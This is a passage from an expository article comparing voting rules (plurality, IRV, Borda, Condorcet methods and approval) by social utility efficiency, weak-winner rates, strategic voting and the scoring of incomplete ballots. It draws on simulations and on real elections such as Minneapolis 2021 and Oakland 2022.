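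Merrill also gave Weber's measure of effectiveness its present name, social utility efficiency. Accurate Democracy's *Comparison of Voting Systems* reproduces results from Merrill's 1988 book for elections with five candidates. The two spatial columns below are for two correlated issues:

| Rule | Random society | Candidates as spread out as voters | Candidates half as spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
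| Plurality | 70% | 64% | −1% |
| Runoff between the top two | 81% | 86% | 28% |
| IRV | 82% | 88% | 40% |
| Coombs | 87% | 96% | 92% |
| Approval | 90% | 96% | 96% |
| Black | 93% | 97% | 96% |
| Borda | 95% | 98% | 97% |

Black's rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise.

The random-society figures for plurality and Borda are higher than Weber's 64.5% and 91.3%. One reason is that Merrill put each voter's utilities on a common scale before adding them, so no voter had more at stake than another. With two candidates, this makes a majority vote 100% efficient, compared with 81.6% in Weber's calculation.

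In the last column, most candidates are moderates. They split the first-choice votes of voters in the middle, while a candidate on the edge may get all the first-choice votes from one wing of the electorate. Plurality therefore does slightly worse than a random choice. IRV does better because it transfers votes, but it still eliminates many moderates early for having too few first-choice votes. The Borda count also gives moderates points for the many ballots that rank them second or third.

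Accurate Democracy also gives results from a 1978 study by Chamberlin and Cohen, who simulated 1,000 voters and four candidates clustered near the centre. The Borda count elected the candidate nearest the centre in 81% of elections, IRV in 33% and plurality in 23%. The candidate furthest from the centre won 0% of elections (rounded) under Borda, 5% under IRV and 38% under plurality.

These results are good evidence that a Borda winner usually has high utility in electorates of this kind. They also avoid the circularity of Ianovski and colleagues' "Borda welfare", since the utilities come from distances, not ranks. But they concern only winners, and the candidate with the highest Borda score may nearly always be a good choice even if the one with the lowest score is often not the worst.

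Merrill also measured how often each rule elects the Condorcet winner when there is one. In the two spatial columns above, IRV did so in 78% and 34% of elections, and Borda in 86% and 84%. A rule that always maximised utility would have elected the Condorcet winner in only 83% and 80%. Merrill concluded that electing the Condorcet winner and maximising utility are very different standards, but that Condorcet winners generally have high utility even when another candidate has more. Black's rule differs from Borda's only when Borda passes over a Condorcet winner, and its social-utility efficiency is almost as high.

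In *The Social Utility of Voting Revisited* (2024), Holliday and Pacuit changed how the measure combines elections. Merrill's efficiency divides the total gain over a random choice by the total possible gain, so elections with a larger possible gain count for more. Suppose in one election the best candidate is 100 units better than a random choice and the winner is 90 units better, while in another the best is 1 unit better and the winner is no better. Merrill's measure gives 90/101, or 89%. Holliday and Pacuit instead average the percentages from each election, which gives 45%. They compared 36 voting methods in a large set of spatial models, using nearly a million hours of processor time. Condorcet methods and the Borda count again did best, and IRV and plurality did much worse.

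### How often IRV elects a weak candidate

A rule that usually elects the best candidate may occasionally elect a terrible one, and an average can hide this. McCune and Wilson therefore count how often IRV elects the weakest of three candidates, under several definitions of weakness. They chose three because they expect the weakest candidate to win much less often with more candidates.

The first two models generate rankings but no utilities. In the "impartial culture", each voter picks one of the six possible rankings as if by rolling a die. In the "impartial anonymous culture", every way of dividing the electorate among the six rankings is equally likely, so one-sided elections are more common. For very large electorates with complete ballots, the probability that IRV elects the Borda loser is about 2.81% in the impartial culture and 4,301/241,920, or 1.78%, in the impartial anonymous culture.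 IRV is more likely to elect the candidate with the most last places than the Borda loser, with probabilities of 7.18% in the first model and 6.38% in the second.

Their calculation shows why the 2.81% is so low. In about 24.5% of impartial-culture elections, the candidate who starts in second place overtakes the leader and wins the final round. This winner has a lower Borda score than the leader in 8.1% of all elections, and a lower score than both the leader and the eliminated candidate in only 1.3%. The remaining 1.5 percentage points come from elections in which the first-round leader wins despite having the lowest Borda score.

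Neither model is realistic. Green-Armytage and colleagues point out that the impartial culture implies that all candidates in a large election get almost the same number of first-place votes. McCune and Wilson include it as a near-worst case, since unusual results are more likely when elections are very close.

For each spatial model, McCune and Wilson simulated 100,000 elections with 4,001 voters each, and defined a voter's utility from a candidate as the negative of the distance between them. The simplest model draws all positions from one bell curve. The polarised model mixes two equal bell curves, centred at −1 and 1, and a lopsided version puts 60% of the voters in the left-hand camp. The two-dimensional models use one of these distributions for each of two issues. McCune and Wilson then repeated the simulations with each voter given a 35% chance of casting a bullet vote, about the typical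 rate in American elections with three candidates.

This table shows how often IRV elected the Borda loser and the candidate with the lowest social utility. In the polarised models, each bell curve has a standard deviation of 0.5. Each unlisted candidate gets half a point in the Borda scores.

| Model | Borda loser, complete ballots | Lowest utility, complete ballots | Borda loser, 35% bullet votes | Lowest utility, 35% bullet votes |
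|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bell curve, one dimension | 1.74% | 0.19% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Polarised, one dimension | 8.86% | 0.69% | 2.3% | 9.8% |
| Polarised 60–40, one dimension | 1.68% | 3.68% | 1.7% | 3.7% |
| One bell curve, two dimensions | 0.33% | 0.11% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Polarised, two dimensions | 12.08% | 2.70% | 0.3% | 21.2% |
| Polarised 60–40, two dimensions | 0.4% | 3.59% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

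Most of these percentages are low compared with random choice, which would elect each kind of weak candidate a third of the time. The exceptions are all in the evenly divided polarised models.

The table also shows that the Borda score can be a poor proxy for social utility. In the one-dimensional polarised model with complete ballots, IRV elected the Borda loser in 8.86% of elections but the lowest-utility candidate in only 0.69%. So in at least 92% of the elections where the IRV winner had the lowest Borda score, another candidate would have been worse for the voters. In the two-dimensional polarised model with bullet votes, by contrast, IRV elected the lowest-utility candidate in 21.2% of elections and the Borda loser in 0.3%, so at most one in 70 of the lowest-utility winners also had the lowest Borda score.

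These error rates cover only Borda losers who won under IRV, not Borda losers in general. McCune and Wilson also looked at elections in which one candidate had both the lowest Borda score and the lowest utility. With complete ballots, IRV seldom elected that candidate except when the electorate was highly polarised. IRV thus tends to screen out the Borda losers who have the lowest utility, so a low Borda score could be a fairly good sign of low utility among all candidates but a poor one among IRV winners.

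### Why the standards disagree

Most of the weak winners in the spatial models come from a center squeeze. In an example with the same general shape as one of McCune and Wilson's simulated elections, candidate B is at −13 on a line, C is at 7 and A is at 11.

| Number of voters | 49 | 25 | 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | −10 | 8 | 10 |
| First choice | B | C | A |
| Second choice | C | A | C |
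| Third choice | A | B | B |

IRV eliminates C, who has the fewest first-place votes, and A then beats B by 51 to 49. C would have beaten A by 74 to 26 and B by 51 to 49. The Borda scores are 125 for C, 98 for B and 77 for A, so the IRV winner, A, has the lowest Borda score. But the voters' total distance is 936 from C, 1,130 from A and 1,270 from B, so B, not A, has the lowest utility.

A's Borda score is low because A and C split the first-place votes of the 51 voters on the right, and the 49 voters on the left all rank A last, since C is slightly nearer to them. B has no competitor on the left, so it gets 49 first-place votes. These keep its score well above A's, even though the 51 voters on the right rank B last.

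If B were at −11 instead of −13, every ballot would stay the same, but the total distance from B would fall to 1,070. A would then have the lowest utility as well as the lowest Borda score. A researcher with only the ballots could not tell the two elections apart.

The example also suggests why bullet votes make IRV elect fewer Borda losers and more lowest-utility candidates. Suppose that B is at −13 and 35% of each group list only their first choice. When IRV eliminates C, only 16.25 votes per 100 voters move to A, so B now wins by 49 to 42.25, despite having the lowest utility of the three. If each unlisted candidate gets half a point, the Borda scores are about 112 for C, 107 for B and 81 for A, which makes A the Borda loser.

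McCune and Wilson do not offer this explanation, and they say they cannot be certain why bullet votes have such a large effect. In individual elections from the one-dimensional polarised model, they found that once some voters cast bullet votes, IRV elected the Borda loser only when two candidates were very close together in one camp and the third was in the other camp, even further from the centre. They do not know why these conditions matter.

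They can also only partly explain why the evenly divided and 60–40 electorates differ. As the two camps become more tightly clustered, IRV elects more Borda losers when the camps are equal, but fewer when one is larger. In the typical 60–40 case, two candidates are in the larger camp and a third is just on the other side of the centre. IRV eliminates the more central of the larger camp's two candidates and elects the more extreme one. That winner can be the Borda loser only if some voters near the centre support the third candidate, and there are hardly any voters near the centre when the camps are tightly clustered.

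### Comparison with plurality and Condorcet methods

McCune and Wilson ran plurality and a Condorcet method on the same kinds of electorate. In the rare cases with no Condorcet winner, their Condorcet method elected the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat was smallest.

In the two-dimensional polarised models, plurality was much more likely than IRV to elect the lowest-utility candidate. The Condorcet method was generally a little less likely to do so than IRV, and the gap was large only when polarisation was extreme. With bullet votes, IRV and the Condorcet method both elected the lowest-utility candidate more often, and at about the same rate. Much of the 21.2% for IRV would therefore remain under a Condorcet method.

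The methods compare quite differently when judged by the Borda count. With complete ballots, a Condorcet winner can't be the Borda loser, so the Condorcet method has an almost perfect record. More surprisingly, plurality does well compared with IRV when the electorate is highly polarised. McCune and Wilson think this is because the plurality winner is often the only candidate in one of the camps, and many first-place votes keep that candidate's Borda score up.

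The 100-voter example shows the same thing. With complete ballots and B at −13, plurality elects B and IRV elects A. Plurality did better by Borda score, since B has 98 points and A has 77, but IRV did better by distance. Someone who compared the two rules only by how often they elect Borda losers could therefore rate plurality higher for electing candidates who are worse for the voters.

McCune and Wilson point out that Condorcet methods also have a drawback. With three candidates and a Condorcet winner, they elect a different candidate from IRV exactly when the Condorcet winner has the fewest first-place votes. In the example, a Condorcet method would elect C, who has 25 of the 100 first-place votes, and McCune and Wilson doubt that voters would always accept such a winner.

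### A Borda winner with the lowest utility

A center squeeze is not the only way for the standards to conflict. Suppose 51 voters are at 0 and 49 are at 10, with candidate A at −4, B at 4.1 and C at 4.2:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from each of the 51 voters at 0 | 4 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Distance from each of the 49 voters at 10 | 14 | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Borda score | 102 | 100 | 98 |
| Total distance from all voters | 890 | 498.2 | 498.4 |

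Of the 100 voters, 51 rank the candidates A, B, C and the other 49 rank them C, B, A. A has a majority of first places, so it is the Condorcet winner and wins under plurality and IRV. It also wins the Borda count. Yet A is by far the worst candidate by total distance, and C, which finishes last in the Borda count, is almost as good as the best candidate.

The 51 voters are nearly indifferent between A and B, because A is only 0.1 units closer to them. The other 49 are 8.1 units further from A than from B. Both groups rank B second, so the Borda count treats the two gaps as equal. A scoring rule that made second place worth more than 0.51 of a first place would have elected B, but nothing in the ballots justifies choosing such a value.

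How bad A is depends on how one compares voters' utilities. If each voter's utilities run from 0 for their last choice to 1 for their first, the totals are 51 for A, 73.9 for B and 49 for C. B is still the best by a wide margin, but C is now slightly worse than A. The Borda count then correctly ranks C last but still elects A instead of B.

The example depends on a large group of voters being almost exactly halfway between candidates. This would be unusual if voters' positions followed a single bell curve, because voters on either side of the halfway point would clearly prefer the nearer candidate. The example is more plausible when a bare majority has little at stake and a large minority has a great deal.

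### Strategic voting under the Borda count

The simulations so far assume that voters rank candidates sincerely. Borda famously replied to critics, "My scheme is intended only for honest men", and Laplace and many later writers worried that voters would "bury" their favourite's strongest rival at the bottom of their ballots. Green-Armytage and colleagues expect successful burying to reduce social utility, but add that its long-term effects are not well understood, because the most common voting rules give voters no reason to do it.

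An example from Accurate Democracy shows the danger of strategic voting under Borda. Four voters rank A, B, C, another four rank B, A, C, and one ranks C, A, B. With sincere ballots, the Borda scores are 13 for A, 12 for B and 2 for C. If B's four supporters bury A by ranking B, C, A, the scores become 9, 12 and 6, and B wins. But if A's four supporters also bury B, the scores become 9 for A, 8 for B and 10 for C. C wins, although eight of the nine voters sincerely rank C last.

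C also appears to be the Condorcet winner on those last ballots, beating both A and B by 5 to 4. IRV would eliminate C and elect A in all three cases, because burying does not change any voter's first choice.

Lehtinen (2007), in *The Borda rule is also intended for dishonest men*, reaches a more favourable conclusion by letting voters weigh the risks. He simulated elections with three candidates and 201 voters, running 2,000 for each combination of settings. Voters have random rankings and differ in how much they like their second choice. Each voter receives a slightly inaccurate estimate, as if from an opinion poll, of the Borda scores that sincere voting would produce, and uses it to judge which candidates are likely to beat which. Voters do not anticipate that others may also vote strategically.

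Lehtinen's simulated voters can misreport their preferences in two ways. A voter who cares little for their second choice may rank that candidate lower to help their favourite. A voter whose favourite has little chance may rank a well-liked second choice first to stop the candidate they like least.

For burying, let U₁, U₂ and U₃ be the voter's utilities for their first, second and third choices, and let p₁₂ be the voter's estimate of the probability that the first choice will get a higher score than the second. The expected gain is:

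(1 − 2 × |p₁₂ − 1/2|) × (U₁ − U₂)

The first factor is 1 if the two candidates seem to be level and 0 if the voter is certain which is ahead. The expected loss is the risk of electing the third choice by mistake:

(1 − p₁₃) × (1 − p₂₃) × [p₁₂ × (U₁ − U₃) + (1 − p₁₂) × (U₂ − U₃)]

Suppose the utilities are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and p₁₂ is 0.7, p₁₃ is 0.8 and p₂₃ is 0.7. The expected gain is 0.24 and the expected loss is about 0.04, so burying looks attractive. If the second choice had a utility of 0.8, the gain would be 0.06 and the loss about 0.05, so the voter would have almost no reason to bury.

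The voter acts only if the gain exceeds the loss by more than a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0, about 60% of voters vote strategically. With a threshold of 0.25, which Lehtinen considers the most realistic, 10% to 12% do.

Strategic voting made the Borda count more likely to elect the candidate with the most utility in nearly all the settings Lehtinen tried. (He calls this likelihood "utilitarian efficiency", but it differs from Merrill's measure, which also gives credit for electing a candidate who is nearly the best.) This happens because, as in the example above, second choices whom voters like a lot lose fewer points to burying, and gain more when voters move them up to first, than second choices whom voters barely tolerate. The insincere ballots therefore contain some information about strength of preference that sincere rankings leave out.

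The improvement was largest when voters who ranked one candidate second tended to like that candidate a lot, while those who ranked another second tended to like that one very little. It was smaller when second choices were on average worth halfway between first and last, as the Borda count assumes. There was still an improvement when voters had poor information, and when voters with one of the six rankings always voted sincerely.

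Burying remains a concern despite Lehtinen's results. When he simulated the two tactics separately, moving a second choice up to first place helped in all settings, but burying helped only when strength of preference was closely related to the voters' rankings. Strategic voting also made the Borda count less likely to elect the Condorcet winner, so whether it helped depends on the standard used to judge the result. The model leaves out the deliberate retaliation that elected C in the nine-voter example, because its voters do not respond to each other's tactics.

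Ianovski and colleagues found that strategic voting usually does harm. In most of their simulations, ten voters chose among 3 to 100 candidates, and one voter knew everyone else's ballot and cast the best possible insincere one. Welfare fell noticeably under the Borda count, but much less than under rules that give middle places nearly as many points as first place. Because the researchers used rank-based measures of welfare, they could not have detected the benefit of strategic voting that Lehtinen found, which comes from strength of preference.

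They also describe two other studies of strategic voting under the Borda count. Lu and colleagues simulated groups of manipulators with incomplete information, using a model of voters fitted to ballots from Dublin West. The manipulators often had a good chance of changing the winner. But they were most likely to succeed with candidates who already had broad support, so the other voters never lost more than 5% of their utility. Bassi ran laboratory elections in which five people chose among four candidates and received money according to who won. Plurality produced higher total payments than Borda or approval voting, but elected the Condorcet winner less often.

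## Real ranked ballots

Simulated voters can rank every candidate, but many real voters rank only some of them. In *Comparative Analysis of Counting Methods Using Documented Ranked Preference Elections*, Calia, Conigliari and colleagues (2023) examined 430 sets of ballots from single-seat elections. On average, 41.8% of voters ranked only one candidate, and 26.4% used every ranking available to them. Some voters choose to leave candidates unranked, but some ballots also limit the number of rankings. In *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, Graham-Squire and McCune (2023) note that Minneapolis lets people rank only three candidates, however many are running. A Borda score for a real election therefore depends partly on what the researcher assumes about the candidates voters left unranked.

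### Scoring an incomplete ballot

With three candidates, the assumption matters only for bullet votes, which list one candidate, because a ballot that ranks two implies that the third is last. On a bullet vote, the listed candidate gets 2 points, and each of the others gets 1 point under optimistic scoring, 0 under pessimistic scoring and half a point under average scoring.

Suppose that six voters list only A, four rank B, C, A, and three rank C, B, A:

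| Scoring | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 12 | 11 | 10 |
| Average | 12 | 14 | 13 |
| Optimistic | 12 | 17 | 16 |

Seven of the 13 voters prefer both B and C to A, so A is the Condorcet loser. Pessimistic scoring still makes A the Borda winner. Now suppose one of the voters who ranked C, B, A lists only A instead. A then has a majority of first places and beats both rivals, but optimistic scoring gives A 14, B 17 and C 15, so A is the Borda loser.

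Both errors come from the bullet votes. Compared with average scoring, pessimistic scoring moves a bullet vote's candidate up half a point against each rival, and optimistic scoring moves the candidate down by the same amount. A candidate whose supporters list nobody else will therefore look strong under pessimistic scoring and weak under optimistic scoring.

Average scoring cannot make either mistake. Fox and Bruyns prove this in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* by replacing every ballot with two copies. If a ballot is incomplete, they add the missing names in some order on one copy and in the reverse order on the other. A bullet vote for A becomes one ballot ranking A, B, C and one ranking A, C, B. Together these give B and C 1 point each, twice the half point each got before. Every candidate's score therefore doubles. Every head-to-head margin doubles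 too, because a voter who listed neither of two candidates now supplies one vote for each.

The new election has complete ballots, the same Borda order and the same head-to-head winners, so the theorem for complete ballots applies to it. Fox and Bruyns state that a Condorcet loser can never win under average scoring. By the same argument, a Condorcet winner can never finish last.

The choice of scoring also affects elimination rules such as Baldwin's, which removes the candidate with the lowest Borda score in each round. Calia and colleagues found that Baldwin's rule would have passed over James Bray, the Condorcet winner, in the American Psychological Association's 2007 presidential election because many ballots were incomplete. Average scoring would have prevented this because it always gives a Condorcet winner an above-average score.

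Optimistic scoring is easier to defend in a voting rule than in a method for judging IRV winners. When a voter ranks only one candidate, it gives that candidate a lead of only 1 point over each rival, so voters never help their favourite by leaving other candidates off. That is a useful incentive in a Borda election, but people voting under IRV had no such incentive, and optimistic scoring still gives their favourite only a 1-point lead if they listed nobody else.

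### How often IRV elects the Borda loser

McCune and Wilson looked for weak winners in 325 Australian, 1,128 Scottish and 401 American elections. The Australian elections are mostly local contests in New South Wales. The American ones are mostly municipal, but include some state and federal races and 27 elections within the American Psychological Association. Only 133 of the American elections, six of the Australian and three of the Scottish had exactly three candidates. McCune and Wilson used IRV eliminations to reduce the rest to three candidates.

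They also repeated the analysis after completing the bullet votes in proportion to the other ballots. If 30 voters rank A, B, C and 20 rank A, C, B, then 60% of A's bullet votes become A, B, C and 40% become A, C, B. This assumes that voters who stopped after A would have split the same way as those who continued.

The table shows the number of elections in which the IRV winner was the Borda loser:

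| Elections | Average | Pessimistic | Optimistic | Completed ballots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia (325) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| United States (401) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Scotland (1,128) | 4 | 10 | 57 | 17 |
| Scotland, one candidate per party (1,128) | 2 | 6 | 13 | 16 |

With completed ballots, the Australian and American rates are about 0.3%, well below the 1.78% and 2.81% that McCune and Wilson calculated for random rankings.

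The zeros under average scoring are not very surprising, because IRV nearly always elects the Condorcet winner, who cannot come last under that scoring. In only a handful of elections could the IRV winner have come last. One is the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, which McCune and McCune (2021) describe in *The Curious Case of the 2021 Minneapolis Ward 2 City Council Election*. IRV eliminated the Condorcet winner, Andy Montroll, and elected Bob Kiss. On their figures for the last three candidates, average scoring gives Montroll 9,592.5 points, Kiss 8,663 and Kurt Wright 8,243.5, so Kiss came second.

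Most Scottish elections fill three or four council seats at once, using a multi-winner relative of IRV, so the "IRV winner" in the table is hypothetical. McCune and Wilson think this format explains Scotland's higher numbers. When they kept only the candidate with the highest Borda score from each party, the optimistic count fell from 57 to 13. But the count for completed ballots fell only from 17 to 16, so having several candidates per party cannot be the whole explanation.

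The 57 is also the least reliable number in the table, because optimistic scoring can put even a majority's first choice last.

Other definitions of weakness give higher figures. With completed ballots, the IRV winner had the most last-place rankings in 19 Australian elections (5.9%), 11 American ones (2.7%) and 101 Scottish ones (9.0%). The Bucklin loser won in 11 Australian, 9 American and 62 Scottish elections.

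McCune and Wilson took most of their data from a larger study of about 4,000 real elections. The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *Empirical analysis of ranked choice voting methods* summarises that study's results and concludes that IRV and Condorcet methods are unlikely to elect "weak" or "fringe" candidates. On the study's data site, Wellesley College's *Studying RCV methods with real election data*, a winner counts as fringe if their Borda score falls below a chosen percentage of the highest score in that election. The site gives results for nine thresholds and says there is no consensus on what makes a candidate fringe. This measure has an advantage over checking whether the winner had the lowest Borda score, because the last of three candidates may be only slightly behind the first.

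### Minneapolis, 2021

This happened in the 2021 election for the Ward 2 seat on the Minneapolis city council. After IRV had eliminated two of the five candidates, McCune and McCune's figures for the remaining three were:

| First choice | Arab second | Gordon second | Worlobah second | Nobody second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yusra Arab | – | 908 | 756 | 1,572 | 3,236 |
| Cam Gordon | 801 | – | 1,177 | 822 | 2,800 |
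| Robin Worlobah | 1,088 | 1,299 | – | 492 | 2,879 |

IRV eliminated Gordon, and Worlobah then beat Arab by 4,056 to 4,037. Head-to-head, Gordon would have beaten Worlobah by 73 votes, and Arab would have beaten Gordon by about 225. According to McCune and McCune, this was the first documented American political election without a Condorcet winner.

The Borda scores depend almost entirely on how one treats the bullet votes:

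| Scoring | Arab | Gordon | Worlobah | Borda loser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 8,361 | 7,807 | 7,691 | Worlobah |
| Average | 9,018 | 8,839 | 8,888 | Gordon |
| Optimistic | 9,675 | 9,871 | 10,085 | Arab |
| Completed in proportion | 8,918 | 8,933 | 8,894 | Worlobah |

Arab had more than three times as many bullet votes as Worlobah. Pessimistic scoring therefore puts Arab first and Worlobah last, while optimistic scoring reverses the entire order. Each finalist wins the Borda count under at least one method.

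The pessimistic and completed-ballot columns of McCune and Wilson's results each contain one American case, and in both it is Worlobah. Neither result is good evidence that Worlobah was a weak candidate. With completed ballots, only 39 points separate first from last, and with average scoring the last candidate has 98% of the first candidate's score. In the 19-voter election, by comparison, A had only 70% of B's score.

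Reducing the field to three candidates also changes Gordon's placing here. When Fox and Bruyns applied average scoring to all five candidates, Arab won and Gordon came second. Among the three finalists, the same method puts Gordon last.

### Oakland, 2022

The 2022 election for a school director in Oakland, California, had three official candidates, so the field did not need reducing. Officials first declared the wrong winner, as McCune (2023) explains in *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election*. A wrong setting made the counting software ignore 235 ballots in the first round because the voter had skipped the first ranking or used it for a write-in candidate. The software eliminated Mike Hutchinson, and Nick Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo. In a correct count, Manigo is eliminated first, 37 votes behind Hutchinson, who then beats Resnick 12,421 to 12,165. Resnick had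 already taken office but resigned, and Hutchinson replaced him in March 2023.

This election has no Condorcet winner either. Hutchinson beats Resnick, Resnick beats Manigo by 12,352 to 11,753, and Manigo beats Hutchinson by 11,370 to 11,322. The Borda scores from McCune's ballot data are:

| Scoring | Hutchinson | Manigo | Resnick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 23,743 | 23,123 | 24,517 |
| Average | 26,536 | 26,156.5 | 26,603.5 |
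| Optimistic | 29,329 | 29,190 | 28,690 |

Resnick, who had the most bullet votes, places first under pessimistic scoring and last under optimistic scoring. Hutchinson, the rightful IRV winner, is never the Borda loser.

Write-in candidates received only 269 first choices, but they affect the result. Oakland let voters rank five names, including two write-ins, so McCune also calculated scores with 4 points for first place. With the write-ins included, Hutchinson wins under pessimistic scoring as well, by 61,969 to Resnick's 61,480.

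McCune thinks Hutchinson was probably the best choice, partly because his one head-to-head loss was the narrowest of the three. He also considers optimistic scoring perhaps the best way to adapt the Borda count to incomplete ballots, whereas Fox and Bruyns prefer average scoring because every ballot then awards the same total number of points. For judging winners, the case for average scoring is stronger because, unlike optimistic scoring, it guarantees that a Condorcet winner will not come last.

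### Hunters Hill, Lismore and Moab

This guarantee matters in practice. In the 2015 election for the Lismore seat in New South Wales's legislative assembly, the IRV winner was also the Condorcet winner, preferred by a majority to each of the other two finalists. But McCune and Wilson found that this candidate was the Borda loser under optimistic scoring. The low score comes from how that method treats bullet votes, as in the second version of the 13-voter example.

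The other Australian case, the 2021 mayoral election in Hunters Hill, is more concerning because IRV did not elect the Condorcet winner. McCune and Wilson interpret this as a center squeeze.

They interpret a 2021 city council election in Moab, Utah, the same way. The IRV winner was both the Bucklin loser and the Borda loser under optimistic scoring, and the Condorcet winner lost. RCVis' *Moab City Council* shows that Jason Taylor led the race for the first seat with 699 first choices, while only seven separated Josie Kovash (462) from Luke Wojciechowski (455). Wojciechowski was the last candidate eliminated before Taylor won.

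Hunters Hill and Moab therefore support a common complaint about IRV, but the head-to-head results show the problem more directly than the Borda scores do. Under average scoring, neither IRV winner was the Borda loser.

### Borda variants in American elections

Fox and Bruyns examined how the Borda count itself would have performed as the voting rule in 421 American elections held between 2004 and 2023. They removed write-in candidates from the ballots, then counted the ballots under five versions of the rule. One uses average scoring. The "modified" version always ranks candidates in the same order as optimistic scoring. The "untreated" version gives unlisted candidates 0 points, but still gives 1 point for last place on a complete ballot.

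The other two versions use average scoring for unlisted candidates but put more weight on the top places. With six candidates, the exponential version gives 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 points, and the quadratic version gives 16, 11, 7, 4, 2 and 1.

| Version | Condorcet winner loses | Majority's first choice loses | Some voters could gain by listing fewer candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 3.1% | 0.4% | 22.3% |
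| Modified | 5.5% | 1.3% | Impossible |
| Untreated | 4.8% | 1.3% | 46.6% |
| Exponential | 2.6% | 0% | 12.1% |
| Quadratic | 3.3% | 0% | 17.8% |

The Condorcet column covers the 419 elections that had a Condorcet winner, all except Minneapolis and Oakland. The majority column covers the 228 in which one candidate had more than half the first-place votes. All five versions elected the same candidate in 91% of elections.

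For comparison, Fox and Bruyns cite Graham-Squire and McCune's finding that IRV failed to elect a Condorcet winner in 1.1% of elections. They warn that the two datasets differ. This probably favors the Borda count in the comparison, because Graham-Squire and McCune included only elections in which nobody had a majority of first places, while more than half of Fox and Bruyns's elections had a majority winner. However, extra support can never make a winner lose under any version of the Borda count, whereas it could have done so under IRV in 1.6% of Graham-Squire and McCune's elections.

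Under average scoring, a majority's first choice lost only once, in a 2022 race for the Alaska House of Representatives. Sarah Vance, a Republican, received 4,960 of the 9,519 first-place votes. Two independents, Louis Flora and Ginger Bryant, received 4,208 and 351. Flora still wins the Borda count by 92.5 points, because 3,907 of Vance's supporters listed nobody else and average scoring gives Flora 1,953.5 points from those ballots. If candidates got no points from voters who did not list them, Vance would beat Flora easily.

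Even with two candidates, the untreated version can elect the one with fewer first choices. In a 2018 council race in San Leandro, California, Aguilar beat Thomas by 11,902 first choices to 11,358. Under the untreated count, a voter who ranked both candidates would have given 2 points to the first and 1 to the second, while a voter who ranked only one would have given 2 points to that candidate and 0 to the other. More of Thomas's supporters than Aguilar's ranked only one candidate, so Thomas would have won by 30,286 points to 30,226.

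### Missing and unused information

None of these methods shows why a voter stopped ranking candidates. Vance's 3,907 bullet voters may have disliked both independents equally, known nothing about them, or seen no point in continuing. Each explanation implies a different benefit from Flora's election, but the ballots are identical in each case. Even complete rankings do not measure utilities, so real ballots cannot confirm or refute the simulations' findings about social utility.

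Reducing an election to three candidates makes the problem worse. If a voter ranked four candidates and IRV eliminated three of them, the ballot becomes a bullet vote. McCune and Wilson acknowledge that their reduced elections contain more bullet votes than real three-candidate elections do, so more of each Borda score comes from the researcher's assumption.

Voters also filled in their lower rankings under a rule that might never count them. In Minneapolis, once three candidates remained, IRV used only the second choices of Gordon's supporters. Supporters of Arab and Worlobah had ranked another finalist second on 4,051 ballots, and all of those rankings count towards the Borda scores. McCune and Wilson report that bullet votes are usually much more common when one candidate has a large majority, presumably because some voters realise that nobody else can win and that a second choice is unlikely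 to matter.

Fox and Bruyns accept that people might vote differently if points decided the result, but expect this to have little effect on how often a Condorcet winner loses. That may be too optimistic, since voters who bury a strong rival can change which candidate the ballots show as the Condorcet winner, as in Foley and Maskin's version of the Alaska election. Such strategic rankings make it harder to predict the result of a Borda election, but careless lower rankings are a bigger concern when judging an IRV winner.

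Short ballots may also make voting rules look more alike than they are. Calia and colleagues found that IRV and the Borda count chose the same winner in 95.1% of 452 single-seat political elections. They suspect that bullet votes are part of the reason, because if every voter listed only one candidate, all the rules they compared would elect the same person.

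## Surveys that ask voters for ratings

Suppose one voter rates three candidates 100, 10 and 0, and another rates them 100, 90 and 0. Both would submit the same ranking, and a Borda count would give the candidates 2, 1 and 0 points on each ballot. Ratings are therefore the nearest thing to direct evidence on whether the gaps between places in a voter's ranking are equal.

An invented election shows how much this can matter. Four voters rank A, B, C, another four rank C, B, A, and one ranks B, A, C. All nine rate their first choice 100 and their last choice 0.

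| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda score | 9 | 10 | 8 |
| Total rating if every second choice gets 10 | 410 | 180 | 400 |
| Total rating if every second choice gets 50 | 450 | 500 | 400 |
| Total rating if every second choice gets 90 | 490 | 820 | 400 |

The Borda winner, B, has less than half the total rating of the Borda loser, C, if second choices get 10, but more than twice C's total if they get 90. The steps only need to be equal on average. For example, if A's four supporters rate B 10 and C's four rate B 90, B's total is again 500.

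Researchers who have only rankings often assume equal steps between ranks anyway. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) uses data from several French voting experiments, some of which collected ratings. For two that collected only rankings, it uses Borda scores as the voters' utilities.

### Elections built from survey ratings

Green-Armytage and colleagues created elections from two survey series that ask people to rate politicians on a "thermometer". One was the Politbarometer, a roughly monthly survey of German voters. From 610 of its surveys, conducted between 1977 and 2008, they took every set of three politicians and used the respondents who had rated all three as the electorate. A survey with 11 politicians, the median number, yields 165 elections, and the total was 126,637. The American National Election Studies provided another 847, from ten presidential election years.

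They treated the ratings as utilities, so the best candidate was the one with the highest total. They then ranked each respondent's three politicians by rating, splitting the vote between the possible orders when ratings tied, and counted the ballots under each of their rules. The table shows some of the German results. The last column gives the share of elections in which no group of voters could have changed their ballots to elect someone they all preferred.

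| Rule | Elects the highest-rated candidate | Cannot be manipulated |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 90.27% | 77.49% |
| IRV | 94.45% | 98.04% |
| Condorcet-Hare | 95.16% | 98.04% |
| Black | 95.24% | 76.92% |
| Approval | 95.37% | 71.88% |
| Borda | 95.42% | 62.26% |
| Highest total rating, rescaled | 95.50% | 70.29% |
| Highest total rating | 100% | 18.14% |

Condorcet-Hare elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the IRV winner otherwise. "Rescaled" means each voter's ratings are stretched or squeezed to run from 0 to 1, so 5, 3 and 2 become 1, 1/3 and 0.

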